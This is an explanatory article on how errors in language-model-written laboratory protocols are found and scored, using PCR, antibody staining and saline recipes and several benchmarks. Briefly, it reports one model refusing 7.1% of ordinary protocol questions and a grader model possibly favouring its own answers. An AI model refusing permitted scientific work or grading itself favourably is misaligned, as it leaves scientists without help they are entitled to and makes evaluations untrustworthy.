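# Errors in laboratory protocols written by language models

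## What a laboratory protocol must specify and how an error in one is established

A laboratory protocol is a set of written instructions for an experiment that specifies the materials, amounts, conditions, and order of steps. Biologists get protocols from journals, suppliers' leaflets, and colleagues, and now also from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can write numbered steps for almost any routine procedure. Scientists who check the results repeatedly find missing steps, wrong amounts or temperatures, catalog numbers that match no product, impossible yields, and a lack of precautions against contamination. Deciding whether something unusual is an error takes some care, because sound protocols vary considerably and protocols written by people also contain mistakes.

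### The parts of a protocol

The polymerase chain reaction, or PCR, makes a convenient example because it is short and very common. It copies one chosen stretch of DNA many times over. The tube holds template DNA (the DNA to copy), two primers (short synthetic strands that mark the ends of the stretch), dNTPs (the four building blocks of DNA), a heat-stable enzyme called Taq polymerase that joins the building blocks together, and a buffer, a salt solution in which the enzyme works. New England Biolabs' *PCR Protocol for Taq DNA Polymerase with Standard Taq Buffer*, a supplier's instruction sheet, gives these amounts for one tube of 50 microlitres (µl):

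| Component | Stock | Volume | In the finished mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction buffer | 10X | 5 µl | 1X |
| dNTPs | 10 mM | 1 µl | 200 µM |
| Forward primer | 10 µM | 1 µl | 0.2 µM (0.05–1 µM) |
| Reverse primer | 10 µM | 1 µl | 0.2 µM (0.05–1 µM) |
| Template DNA | varies | varies | under 1,000 ng |
| Taq polymerase | not listed | 0.25 µl | 1.25 units |
| Water | – | to 50 µl | – |

A volume specifies how much reagent to add only if the stock concentration is also known. A stock is the concentrated solution kept in the freezer, and the final concentration is the reagent's concentration once everything is in the tube. One microlitre of a 10 millimolar (mM) stock in a total of 50 µl is diluted fiftyfold, to 0.2 mM, or 200 micromolar (µM). Someone who uses the same volume of a 100 mM stock ends up with ten times too much. The sheet does not give the enzyme's stock concentration, which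 works out at 5 units per microlitre; the company presumably expects the reader to find it on the tube.

The protocol must also specify the reaction conditions. The machine first holds the mixture at 95 °C for 30 seconds to separate the two strands of the template. It then runs 25 to 30 cycles, each with a short step at 95 °C, a step at 45 to 68 °C in which the primers bind, and a step at 68 °C in which the enzyme copies the template, lasting one minute per thousand bases. It ends with five more minutes at 68 °C. The protocol must also specify the order of the work. The reader assembles the mixture on ice and moves it quickly to a machine that is already hot, because primers can bind in the wrong places if the tube is left warm.

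The sheet omits two parts that an experienced reader supplies without thinking. The first is the controls, which are samples run alongside the experiment to show whether its result has another cause. *Polymerase Chain Reaction* (2012), a teaching protocol in a video journal, includes a negative control (everything except the template, with extra water to make up the volume) and, where reagents allow, a positive control with DNA and primers already known to work. The second part is the expected result. For a yeast gene called GAL3, the same protocol lists the expected result as a single band 2,098 base pairs long on a gel, a slab in which an electric current separates DNA by size. The reader needs that length to tell whether the band is the right one.

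Giraldo, Garcia and Corcho (2018), in *A guideline for reporting experimental protocols in life sciences*, examined 530 protocols and produced a checklist of 17 elements, including the purpose, reagents, version number and license. The scientists they consulted were surprised by one element, consumables such as disposable tips and tubes. None of the nine journals whose author guidelines they examined asked for consumables, although a protocol that omits filtered pipette tips can lead to cross-contamination.

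### Why a difference is not yet an error

Laboratory protocols leave out some details and rely on the reader's training to supply them. According to *Using semantics for representing experimental protocols*, one common procedure for finding where proteins sit on DNA has 90 steps and uses more than 30 reagents and 10 devices. Describing every hand movement in such a procedure would hardly be practical. Giraldo and colleagues quote a typical instruction, "Store the samples at room temperature until sample digestion", which gives neither an exact temperature nor a time.

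*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent cancer papers. None was reported in enough detail for the team to design a repeat without asking the original authors. Seventeen needed only a few clarifications, but even for one of those, the paper lacked catalog numbers and the cell density at a key step. When nobody could supply a missing detail, the team sometimes used the standard practice of the laboratory doing the repeat. Authors also change a method and then write that they worked "as previously described", a habit that *Reproducibility2020* lists among the obstacles to repeating published work.

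A single published version is therefore a poor standard for judging a protocol. Thermo Fisher's *Taq DNA Polymerase, recombinant*, a rival supplier's sheet for the same reaction, sets each primer at 0.5 µM and adds magnesium, which the enzyme needs, from a separate tube. New England Biolabs sets each primer at 0.2 µM and includes the magnesium in the buffer. Both recipes give 1.5 mM magnesium, and both primer concentrations fall within the range in the table above. A university group, the Chen Lab, uses 100 picomoles of each primer, which is ten times the New England Biolabs amount and twice the top of that range. The larger amount may be wasteful, may encourage the primers to stick to each other, or may suit the group's work perfectly well, and a reader can't tell which by comparing the two recipes.

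Differences from a published protocol are often deliberate, because scientists routinely adapt protocols to their own samples and equipment. This is common enough that *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws 149 test questions for language models from changes made by working scientists.

A difference between protocols is an error when it conflicts with another step, the purpose of the experiment, or an established fact. Suppose a model takes its steps from New England Biolabs and its buffer from Thermo Fisher. The Thermo Fisher buffer contains no magnesium and no step adds any, so the reaction will not run, even though every line comes from a reputable source.

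### Types of error and degrees of harm

A scheme of four types, which comes from Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *BioPRM*, covers most of what goes wrong. In the PCR example they look like this:

- An action error is a wrong operation. The protocol tells the reader to spin the tube and throw away the liquid, when the spin was only there to collect the liquid at the bottom.
- A material error is a wrong, unsuitable or non-existent material, such as a polymerase that 95 °C destroys in place of Taq.
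- A parameter error is a wrong value, unit or relation: a primer-binding step at 95 °C, say, where primers cannot hold on to the template.
- A state error is a step that relies on something no earlier step has produced, or that is no longer available. "Add 1 µl of the diluted yeast DNA" is a state error if nobody has diluted any.

An omission is a necessary step, amount or condition that the protocol leaves out. It often becomes apparent only at a later step, as a state error, as in the last example. The types of error overlap. The missing magnesium could count as a material error (the wrong buffer), a parameter error (0 mM instead of 1.5 mM) or an omission, so people who label errors have to agree on a rule for such cases.

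The type of error is a poor guide to how much damage it does. Some errors stop the experiment. Without magnesium, for example, there is no product even if the reader does everything else right. Other errors weaken the experiment. In *Polymerase Chain Reaction*, the experimenters lowered the primer-binding temperature for the yeast gene from 61 to 58 °C, lengthened the copying step from 60 to 90 seconds and ran 35 cycles instead of 30. None of these values would look wrong to a reader, but together they turned one clean band into a smear. Omitting the negative control also weakens an experiment, and is arguably worse than an outright failure because a contaminated pipette can produce a convincing band.

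Some faults do not matter. The volumes in the Chen Lab recipe add up to 48 µl instead of 50, so every ingredient is about 4% more concentrated than intended, which will not make a PCR fail. The phrase "1 µl of 10 mM dNTPs" is ambiguous. New England Biolabs uses it to mean 10 mM of each of the four building blocks, while in *Polymerase Chain Reaction* it means 10 mM of all four together, a fourfold difference. This too is mostly harmless, because the reaction tolerates 20 to 200 µM of each, and the two readings give 200 and 50 µM.

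How serious an error is also depends on the purpose of the experiment. More magnesium generally produces more product, but also more copying mistakes. The extra mistakes are acceptable when a scientist only wants to know whether a gene is present, but may not be when the scientist plans to clone the copy and use it.

### Four ways to establish an error

The easiest way to establish an error is for an expert to read the protocol, and some errors can be found without a second document. In New England Biolabs' *Protocol for Hot Start Taq DNA Polymerase with Standard Taq Reaction Buffer* (2012), which covers a close relative of the enzyme above, the dNTP row lists 1 µl of a 10 mM stock and a final concentration of 200 mM. Dilution cannot make the stock twenty times more concentrated. The unit should be µM, as it is further down the same sheet. Someone who pipettes by the volume column gets the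 right mixture and may never notice the error, but working backwards from the final concentration gives 1,000 µl of stock for a 50 µl reaction.

*Polymerase Chain Reaction* also contains a slip, giving the concentration of Sigma-Aldrich's Taq as 0.5 units per microlitre in the text and 5 in a table. At the lower concentration, the tube would contain less enzyme than the minimum stated in the same line of text. Sigma-Aldrich sells its standard Taq at 5 units per microlitre.

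An expert cannot tell from reading a protocol how a particular sample will behave. For the yeast gene, the experimenters in *Polymerase Chain Reaction* tried magnesium concentrations from 0 to 5 mM. The manufacturer recommended 1.5 mM, which no expert would object to, but that concentration produced no band. A band appeared at 2.5 mM, and 4 mM worked best. The cancer replication project showed the same limit on a larger scale. Independent reviewers had approved every protocol before work began, yet Errington and colleagues found that 67% of them needed changes once the work was under way. Not all of those changes will have corrected mistakes, since cells and animals vary, but the reviewers had not foreseen them.

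Comparison with a reference protocol, a trusted version of the same procedure, needs less expertise, and software can do it thousands of times. *BioProBench* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) scores protocols from language models partly in this way. Its program turns each step into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and counts a reference step as covered if some step in the model's text is similar enough. This score can penalise a valid alternative, and it can miss a fatal error because changing "200 µM" to "200 mM" barely changes the sentence. The reference may also be wrong, and a model that copied the faulty dNTP row would match it perfectly. Shao and colleagues use reference protocols to label their data, but do not claim that following one guarantees a successful experiment.

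Because answers known with certainty are scarce, test makers insert errors themselves. They change one thing in a protocol they believe to be sound, then ask a person or a model to find the error. Liu and colleagues alter reagents, parameters and operations, while each protocol in BioLP-bench, a test from 2024, contains one inserted critical mistake. Scoring is then easy, provided that the change stops the protocol from working properly. Raising the primers from 0.2 to 0.5 µM does not, so a tester who records that change as an error makes the answer key wrong. Testers also choose which errors to insert, and these may not resemble the ones that language models make on their own.

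A model that is good at finding inserted errors is not necessarily good at writing protocols. A checker receives a protocol that is nearly all correct, and the surrounding steps help reveal the error, whereas a writer has to get every material, amount and condition right from scratch. If a model made the correct choice 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would write a faultless 90-step protocol, with one choice per step, about 40% of the time. Writing can also be easier than checking, because a writer can avoid an unfamiliar technique but a checker has to judge whatever is on the page. Liu and colleagues treat error-finding and protocol-writing as separate tasks, and a result on one is weak evidence about the other.

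Running the procedure is the only way to test whether it works. But a failed PCR doesn't show which line of the protocol is wrong, or whether any line is, since the cause may be a stale reagent or a handling mistake. *Polymerase Chain Reaction* recommends ruling out human error first, then replacing the reagents one at a time until the problem is found. A successful run doesn't prove that the protocol is correct either, because a trained scientist corrects small faults without noticing, and the procedure that worked may differ slightly from the written one. It also shows only that the procedure worked on one sample in one laboratory. Running experiments is expensive too, and the team in the cancer project completed 50 of its 193.

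### Who needs these judgments

Bench scientists need accurate and complete protocols because a bad one wastes reagents and weeks of work, or, if it lacks a control, can produce a false result that looks true. A trained technician may question a final concentration of 200 mM and would fill in a missing detail from habit. In an automated laboratory, software passes the written instructions to machines, and nobody at the bench makes these corrections. Liu and colleagues cite the spread of such laboratories as a main reason for wanting protocols that software can interpret reliably.

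The remaining group is evaluators at AI companies and in government, who try to estimate how much practical help a language model could give someone attempting dangerous biological work. They can use harmless protocols as a stand-in for dangerous ones. Wrongly reporting a fault is a more serious mistake for them than missing one, while the reverse is true for a bench scientist about to start an experiment. An evaluator who counts every departure from a reference as a fault will underestimate what the model can do, and may therefore judge an unsafe system to be safe.

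## Checking that every step is present and in a workable order

Before checking any numbers, it makes sense to check whether someone could carry out the protocol from top to bottom. A missing step is harder to notice than a wrong temperature because it isn't on the page, and the text around the gap usually still reads smoothly, so rereading is a weak check. A better one is to list what each step needs and find the earlier step, or the entry in the materials list, that supplies it. If nothing supplies it, the protocol has an omission, and if a later step supplies it, the order is wrong.

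### Tracing what each step needs

Antibody staining of cultured cells is a good procedure to practise on because each step depends on the earlier ones in a fairly obvious way. Biologists use it to see where a protein is in a cell. Sivakumar and colleagues give the usual sequence as fixation, permeabilization, labelling and mounting. The version below stains tubulin, a protein that forms part of the cell's internal scaffolding. A primary antibody, made in a mouse, binds to the tubulin, and a secondary antibody carrying a green fluorescent dye binds to the mouse antibody. The table omits the washes between steps.

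| Step | What it needs | What supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Grow human cells on a glass coverslip | Cells, growth medium, coverslip | Materials list |
| 2. Fix the cells with formaldehyde | Cells attached to the glass | Step 1 |
| 3. Permeabilize the cells with a detergent, Triton X-100 | Cells firm enough to survive the detergent | Step 2 |
| 4. Block with albumin | A way into the cell | Step 3 |
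| 5. Incubate with the primary antibody | A way into the cell, and sticky surfaces already covered | Steps 3 and 4 |
| 6. Incubate with the secondary antibody | Mouse antibody already attached to the tubulin | Step 5 |
| 7. Stain the DNA with DAPI, a blue dye | Fixed cells, which let this small molecule through | Step 2 |
| 8. Mount the coverslip on a slide | Cells that carry both dyes | Steps 6 and 7 |

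Formaldehyde links the cell's proteins together so that the cell keeps its shape. The detergent then makes holes in the outer membrane. Albumin, a protein, coats the places where an antibody might stick by accident.

Filling in the middle column requires some knowledge of biology. A reader who knows nothing about cells can see that "add the primary antibody" requires an antibody and look for it in the materials list, but can't tell from the instruction that the membrane must be open. A program that only matches the names of materials would detect a missing antibody dilution but miss the absence of the detergent step that opens the membrane.

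Whatever a step needs must also still be there when the step begins. Some cells carry a gene for green fluorescent protein (GFP), which glows without any antibody. Methanol, an alternative to formaldehyde for fixing cells, can destroy that glow. If a protocol fixes these cells in methanol and later calls for photographing the GFP, the signal may already be gone, even though no material or step is missing from the protocol.

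It also helps to run the check backwards, by looking for the step that uses each material and each product. If Triton X-100 is in the materials list but no step calls for it, the writer may have dropped a step. The extra item may also be harmless, since people copy materials lists from one protocol to another without removing what they don't need.

### Removing the permeabilization step

Suppose a model writes this protocol without step 3. The check reveals the omission at steps 4 and 5, because both require a way into the cell and no earlier step provides one.

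An experimenter who misses the fault will get what looks like a valid negative result. Formaldehyde leaves most of the membrane in place, and an antibody is too big to cross it. Under the microscope, the nuclei are blue and the cells look healthy, but there is almost no green, although a few damaged cells may glow because their membranes have torn. The experimenter would know that the cells have tubulin, since all human cells do, but with a less familiar protein might conclude that the cells don't make it.

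A protocol that doesn't list permeabilization as a step may still be complete if the antibody can reach its target. Methanol permeabilizes the membrane while it fixes the cell, so a methanol protocol can do without detergent. Some protocols include the detergent in the blocking solution instead of listing permeabilization separately. If the target is on the outside of the cell, the antibody doesn't need to get in. Checking step names against a standard list would wrongly flag an omission in all three cases.

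### Swapping two steps

The experiment also fails if the protocol includes the detergent but swaps steps 5 and 6. The secondary antibody goes on first, has no mouse antibody to bind to, and is washed away. The mouse antibody then binds to the tubulin, but it carries no dye. The experimenter again sees blue nuclei and no green, although every step is present and every amount is correct. The image looks the same as when the detergent is missing, so rereading the protocol is an easier way to find the cause than repeating the experiment.

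Other swaps in the same protocol do less damage. If blocking comes after the primary antibody, the antibody has already bound to unintended targets and the cells appear against a green haze, though the image may still be usable. Adding the DAPI before the secondary antibody hardly changes the result, and many laboratories add the two together.

Permeabilizing cells before fixing them is normally an error, because the detergent washes out much of their loose contents and may lift them off the glass. But some microscopists do it briefly on purpose, to clear away loose protein and see only what is anchored. A reader therefore can't judge this order unless the protocol gives the reason for it.

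### Other kinds of omission

Protocols can also include a step but leave out a detail, such as an amount or a setting. "Incubate with the primary antibody", for example, gives no dilution or time. A missing wash time rarely matters, but a missing dilution can, because the right one varies greatly between antibodies. Too little antibody gives a faint image, and too much gives a hazy one. The reader can often find the right dilution in the supplier's leaflet.

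A protocol may also omit the composition of a mixture. "Block for 30 minutes in blocking buffer" is a complete instruction only if the protocol includes the buffer's recipe. Checking that the protocol supplies everything each step needs will easily reveal this gap, but an experienced reader may overlook it and use their laboratory's usual recipe. If the writer's buffer contained detergent and the reader's does not, the experiment fails just as it would if a necessary step were missing.

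The last kind is handling skill. The cells must not dry out between washes. Liquid should run in at the edge of the dish, because a jet aimed at the cells will knock them off. The coverslip must go on the slide with the cells facing the right way. Experts often leave such things out because they no longer notice doing them. The check is weakest here because people can only list needs in the middle column if they think of them.

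*BioPlanner* (O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence about how common these kinds of error are. It tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, on 100 biology protocols from Protocols.io, a website where scientists share their methods. GPT-4 rewrote each protocol as pseudocode, a set of short commands that resemble a computer program. A laboratory scientist then compared the results with the originals line by line and corrected them.

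Of the 100 rewritten protocols, 59 needed no edits, 24 needed edits to between one and three lines, and 17 needed more. The 41 edited files averaged 11.8 line edits each. Even if all 24 lightly edited files had three edits, the other 17 must have averaged at least 24, while the average rewritten protocol was only about 17 lines long. The heavily edited files were presumably either long protocols or ones that the scientist more or less rewrote, and they contained most of the edits.

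The most common fault was a number without a unit, even though the software was supposed to send any such number back to GPT-4 for correction. O'Donoghue and colleagues judged that in most cases a missing unit would not stop a competent scientist. Two less frequent faults, both described above, did more harm. GPT-4 lost details from long passages about how to handle a sample, and it failed to explain what a material such as a buffer contained. Because the most frequent error was also among the least harmful, a count of errors would be a poor measure of how usable the protocols were.

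The 59% figure is weak evidence of how well a model writes protocols. GPT-4 was given a complete human protocol to transcribe, so it didn't have to decide which steps the experiment needed or what order they should go in. The details it lost were in the original. A model writing from scratch has no original to work from and might do worse, although GPT-4 is now more than three years old.

Another experiment in the same paper did test order. O'Donoghue and colleagues gave each model a half-finished protocol and a list of possible operations, and asked it to choose the next one. GPT-4 chose correctly 70.6% of the time when the list was in its original order, which tended to follow the order of the protocol. When they shuffled the list, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 57.0%, and the older GPT-3.5's fell from 65% to 36.1%. Both models had evidently relied partly on the order of the list.

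### Scoring the order of steps automatically

Reading protocols line by line is slow, and developers need a score for every attempt a model makes in training. In *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built such a score and used it to train Thoth, a protocol-writing model. They report that protocols from existing models often contain steps in the wrong order, redundant operations and invented actions. They drew their training material, SciRecipe, from more than 12,000 published protocols in 27 areas of biology.

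The score breaks each step into an action, the objects it acts on, and its parameters, such as a time or temperature. It then compares the result with one reference protocol in three ways.

- For the number of steps, a protocol gets 1 if it has as many as the reference. If the numbers differ by *d*, it gets cos(π*d*/2*M*), where *M* is 60% of the number of reference steps, rounded down. A difference of *M* or more gets zero.
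- For order, it gets 1 if its list of actions is identical to the reference list, or if one list is the same as the other with some actions removed. Any other order gets zero.
- For content, each matched step gets up to 1 for the right objects and up to 0.5 for the right parameters, with a small deduction if the step is out of position. The score uses the average over the matched steps.

The total is the step-count score multiplied by the sum of the order and content scores, so a perfect protocol gets 2.5. (A further penalty applies to wordy steps.) The staining protocol has eight steps, which makes *M* equal to 4. Suppose both antibody steps have the action "incubate", and everything else matches the reference. The formula then gives these results:

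| Change to the staining protocol | Effect on the experiment | Share of the maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Permeabilization removed | No green signal | About 91% |
| Primary and secondary antibodies swapped | No green signal | At least 85% |
| DAPI added before the secondary antibody | Almost none | At most 60% |

Removing permeabilization lowers the score only slightly, because seven steps is close to eight and the remaining actions are still in the reference order. Swapping the antibodies leaves the list of actions unchanged, since both are "incubate", so only the objects in two steps fail to match. Moving the DAPI step is the only one of the three changes that doesn't matter, but it gets the lowest score because it changes the list of actions, and the protocol loses the full point awarded for order.

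Sun and colleagues justify this design by arguing that working scientists do repeat or skip some steps, whereas a protocol in the wrong order is invalid however similar its wording. That is true of many protocols, and the score may still help improve a model across thousands of them. But it doesn't account for which steps depend on which, and the staining example shows how much that matters.

On a scale of 0 to 100, Thoth scored 25.5 for strict order, just ahead of GPT-4o at 24.0 and well ahead of GPT-5 at 11.4. On a looser measure, which gives partial credit for sequences that a protocol shares with the reference, Thoth scored 75.3. Much of the gap between Thoth's two scores probably comes from protocols that differ from the reference in a few places, and some of these differences are harmless. The strict score therefore doesn't show that about three-quarters of Thoth's protocols were out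 of order.

The length of a protocol also affects its order score. When Sun and colleagues removed the reward for matching the number of steps but kept the reward for order, Thoth's strict-order score fell from 25.5 to 6.8. They found that models designed to reason at length did poorly, which they attributed to overly complicated protocols. A longer protocol isn't necessarily wrong, since it may just describe the washes separately. Thoth also had an advantage over the other models because its training rewarded the same features that the test measured.

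Another way to test order is to shuffle the steps of a human-written protocol and ask a model to put them back in order, as one task in Liu and colleagues' benchmark does. No steps are missing, so the test measures order separately from omissions. It still has the problem of the DAPI step, though, because a different but workable order counts as wrong.

### When a change is not carried through

Changing one step of a complete, well-ordered protocol can make a later step wrong. Suppose the laboratory has run out of the mouse antibody and has one from a rabbit that binds tubulin equally well. If someone changes only step 5, step 6 will still call for a secondary antibody that binds to mouse antibodies. It won't bind to the rabbit antibody, so the experimenter will see blue nuclei but no green tubulin.

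Replacing the detergent in one step can also require changes to later steps. Saponin is gentler than Triton X-100, but the openings it makes can close again once it is gone. Someone who switches to saponin in step 3 therefore has to add it to the antibody solutions and washes as well. Its absence there is easy to miss because those steps were correct before the change and still look correct.

The reader can also use the table of needs after changing a step. They look down the right-hand column for every later step that relies on the changed one and check whether the new version still supplies what each later step needs.

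BenchBench-Protocol, which Benchling released in August 2026, tests language models on 149 tasks. The largest group, 38 tasks, asks the model to audit a plan, which includes finding what is missing or out of order. Sivakumar and colleagues drew the tasks from Benchling's software for planning and recording laboratory work, by comparing 96 published protocols with the versions that scientists had adapted. At least two scientists with doctorates and three years of laboratory experience reviewed each task.

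In each task, the model gets a published protocol and a question written in a scientist's style, and writes a free-text answer. A model grader gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of a list of weighted criteria. The final score is the weighted total divided by the maximum possible.

The rabbit antibody can serve as an example, with criteria and weights invented for illustration. The scientist asks what else must change if the primary antibody comes from a rabbit. The list has three criteria:

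- The answer replaces the secondary antibody with one that binds rabbit antibodies (weight 5).
- It recommends testing a few dilutions of the new primary antibody (weight 3).
- It checks that the microscope can detect the dye on the new secondary antibody (weight 2).

An answer that gets full credit for the secondary antibody, partial credit for the dilution and nothing for the dye scores 13 out of 20, or 65%. If the dye is a common green one, the experiment will probably work. An answer that deals fully with the dilution and the dye but keeps the old secondary antibody scores 10 out of 20, or 50%, and the experiment will certainly fail. The 15-point difference doesn't show that only the first answer is usable.

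Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored highest on the real tasks, with 59.2%. The other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. All nine could search the internet and ran at their highest reasoning settings, so a lack of reference material is unlikely to explain the lost marks. Sivakumar and colleagues also had each model answer every question ten times. Counting only the best of the ten answers raised Claude Opus 5's score to 75.3%, but identifying the best answer required the grading criteria, which a scientist at the bench would not have.

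An answer that scores 59.2% has missed some of the points that the reviewers wanted, but it does not necessarily contain a false statement, so these percentages are not error rates. Sivakumar and colleagues chose difficult tasks, and models may do better on the routine adjustments that make up most laboratory work. No scientists took the test, so it is unclear whether a good postdoc would score above or below 59.2%. Each model also had to answer in a single response, whereas in practice it could have asked the scientist which reagents and instruments were available.

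Answers in the wrong format and refusals counted as zero, so some of the low scores have little to do with biology. GLM 5.2 formatted its answer wrongly in 12.1% of its attempts, and leaving those out would raise its score from 36.9% to about 42%. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which came last, refused 7.1% of the requests.

Another weakness is that GPT-5.6 Terra graded all the answers and was also one of the nine models tested. Sivakumar and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 regrade 20 of the tasks. In the main text they report no significant difference between graders, but their appendix shows that every model scored higher with Claude Opus 5 as the grader, by an average of 5.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval that excludes zero. Claude Opus 5's own score rose the most, by 10.6 points. That could be favouritism, or Claude Opus 5 may have recognised good points in its own answers that the other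 grader missed. The top three models kept their order, so the ranking seems more reliable than the percentages.

In the post *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Benchling's president, Singhal, reports that the models treated a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it wasn't. They also read measurements as results without considering how the instrument was calibrated, and missed small changes in physical technique that can ruin an experiment. The lapses in technique fit what O'Donoghue and colleagues saw in 2023, when GPT-4 lost the details of handling. Models may still be weak on technique because scientists write so little about it, although neither study tested that explanation.

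Benchling sells software that helps models with laboratory work, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that they need help. In an interview with Buntz (2026), in *Benchling envisions vibe coding cutting R&D app development time*, Benchling's head of AI, Nicholas Larus-Stone, acknowledged that the test covers "only one type of question" and leaves out the software and human review that would accompany a model in practice.

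Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports two protocol tests, one of them also made by Benchling. In that test, a model must take a protocol from the internet and extend it. Claude Opus 5 scored 78.4%, ahead of Claude Mythos 5 at 68.1% and the older Claude Opus 4.8 at 62.3%. Anthropic does not identify this test as BenchBench-Protocol, and the two scores for Claude Opus 5 are too far apart to treat as results on the same tasks.

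The models ranked differently on Anthropic's other protocol test, which asks them to find and fix errors. Claude Mythos 5 led with 66.7%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 61.1%, slightly below Claude Sonnet 5, which had come last at extending protocols. So the model that is best at adapting a protocol may not be the best at checking the adapted version for mistakes.

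## Recalculating concentrations, temperatures, volumes and promised yields

A protocol with every step in the right order can still fail because of one wrong number. Numbers are in some ways easier to check than steps, because most of them depend on other numbers in the same protocol and a reader can recalculate them. But recalculating doesn't catch wrong inputs, and a wrong number often comes from correct arithmetic on the wrong salt, stock or enzyme.

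### A recipe for saline

Phosphate-buffered saline (PBS) is salt water with phosphate added to hold the pH near 7.4. Biologists use it to rinse cells because it is about as salty as the fluid inside them. In *Not wanted*, a humorous column by a working researcher, Partridge describes asking an early version of ChatGPT for a recipe. He got six clear steps and was impressed until he read them closely. The recipe used distilled water instead of deionised, left out potassium chloride, and gave phosphate concentrations that were "about four times wrong".

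These faults aren't equally serious. Calling for distilled water is hardly an error, since several published recipes do the same. Partridge concedes that technicians also leave out the potassium chloride and that the buffer works without it. The phosphate matters most because it absorbs stray acid, and a buffer with a quarter of the phosphate can absorb only about a quarter as much. Partridge doesn't print the recipe or mention whether it had too much phosphate or too little. One anecdote about an old model can't show how often current models make such mistakes, but PBS is a good recipe to practise on because it is easy to recalculate.

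The concentration of a salt is its mass divided by its molar mass (the mass of one mole) and by the volume. For 8 g of sodium chloride in a litre, that is 8 ÷ 58.44 = 0.137 moles per litre, or 137 mM. The table shows this calculation for each salt in *Phosphate-buffered saline (PBS)* (2006), a standard recipe from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press.

| Salt | Mass per litre | Molar mass (g/mol) | Recalculated | In the recipe |
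|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium chloride, NaCl | 8 g | 58.44 | 136.9 mM | 137 mM |
| Potassium chloride, KCl | 0.2 g | 74.55 | 2.7 mM | 2.7 mM |
| Disodium phosphate, Na₂HPO₄ | 1.44 g | 141.96 | 10.1 mM | 10 mM |
| Monopotassium phosphate, KH₂PO₄ | 0.24 g | 136.09 | 1.8 mM | 1.8 mM |

The published recipe passes the recalculation. A model's recipe doesn't have to match it exactly, since two versions are in use. *Phosphate-Buffered Saline (PBS; pH 7.4)* (2024), from the same publisher, has 8 mM disodium phosphate and 1.5 mM monopotassium phosphate, about 20% less phosphate in total. A fourfold error in either direction is well outside that range.

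Recalculating can also expose a wrong chemical name. *PBS (A)* (2011) lists 1.14 g of NaH₂PO₄ per litre and a final concentration of 8.0 mM, but that mass would give 9.5 mM. The numbers fit Na₂HPO₄, which *PBS(D)* (2011) lists with the same mass and concentration. The misprint's effect on pH matters more than the 1.5 mM difference. NaH₂PO₄ is an acidic form of phosphate, as is the KH₂PO₄ in the same recipe, so the mixture would start below pH 5. The recipe then calls for hydrochloric acid to bring the pH to 7.2, but adding acid would lower it further.

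### Weighing the wrong form of a salt

Suppliers sell disodium phosphate either dry (anhydrous) or with 2, 7 or 12 molecules of water in the crystal for each unit of salt. The water adds mass but no phosphate. If a protocol calls for 1.42 g per litre, which is 10 mM of the anhydrous salt, and the bottle contains one of the other forms, the solution will be weaker than 10 mM.

| Form in the bottle | Molar mass (g/mol) | Mass needed for 10 mM | What 1.42 g gives |
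|---|---|---|---|
| Anhydrous | 142.0 | 1.42 g | 10.0 mM |
| Dihydrate (2 water) | 178.0 | 1.78 g | 8.0 mM |
| Heptahydrate (7 water) | 268.1 | 2.68 g | 5.3 mM |
| Dodecahydrate (12 water) | 358.1 | 3.58 g | 4.0 mM |

The correct mass of a salt depends on its hydrate form, and the mass for any of the forms would look normal in a recipe. A protocol that lists only "1.42 g disodium phosphate" works in a laboratory that stocks the anhydrous salt, but gives 60% too little phosphate in one that stocks the dodecahydrate. OpenWetWare's *PBS*, a page on a site where scientists share methods, avoids the problem by listing three alternative masses for its concentrated stock (14.4 g anhydrous, 18.1 g dihydrate or 27.2 g heptahydrate), each of which gives about 101 mM.

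A pH meter can reveal the mistake, because the pH depends on the ratio of disodium to monopotassium phosphate. Reducing the disodium phosphate from 10 to 4 mM lowers the pH by log₁₀(10/4), or about 0.4. Adding the hydrochloric acid called for in the standard recipe would lower it further. A mix-up between hydrates can't by itself explain Partridge's factor of four, because even the dodecahydrate gives only a 2.5-fold error.

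People make this mistake too. The supplier Enco's *Protocol* gives the anhydrous mass, 14.4 g per litre of concentrate, but names the dihydrate. The diluted saline therefore contains 8.1 mM instead of 10 mM, which is harmless because it happens to match the 2024 recipe. Fitzpatrick's *PBS (1x in 1L)* lists 2.15 g of disodium phosphate as 15 mM, which is correct for the anhydrous salt. But 2.15 g of the heptahydrate would give 8.0 mM, also the figure in the 2024 recipe. Somebody may have copied a heptahydrate mass, dropped the "7H₂O", and then recalculated the concentration for the anhydrous salt. If so, checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake, because the listed mass and concentration now agree.

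The size of the deviation that counts as an error depends on the reagent. Sun and colleagues had a language model screen question-and-answer pairs about protocols and report only severe errors, such as a concentration "off by an order of magnitude". This instruction keeps the model from flagging valid alternatives. But a model that applied the tenfold threshold literally would accept Partridge's phosphate and every mistake in the table above, and might flag a tenfold change in nucleotides that PCR tolerates.

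### Diluting a stock

Most of the volumes in a protocol come from one formula, C₁V₁ = C₂V₂, where C₁ is the concentration of the stock, V₁ is the volume of stock added, and C₂ and V₂ are the concentration and volume of the finished mixture. Each side equals the amount of reagent, which doesn't change when water is added.

Making 500 ml of ordinary (1×) PBS from a stock ten times as strong (10×) takes 1 × 500 ÷ 10 = 50 ml of stock (V₁) and 450 ml of water. *Phosphate-Buffered Saline (PBS; 1×)* (2023) uses the same proportion, one volume of stock to nine of water. Many protocols write this as "1:10", which some readers take to mean one part stock plus ten parts water. That gives 0.91×, which is close enough for rinsing cells, but the same misreading of "1:2" with a 2× stock gives 0.67×, which is too dilute.

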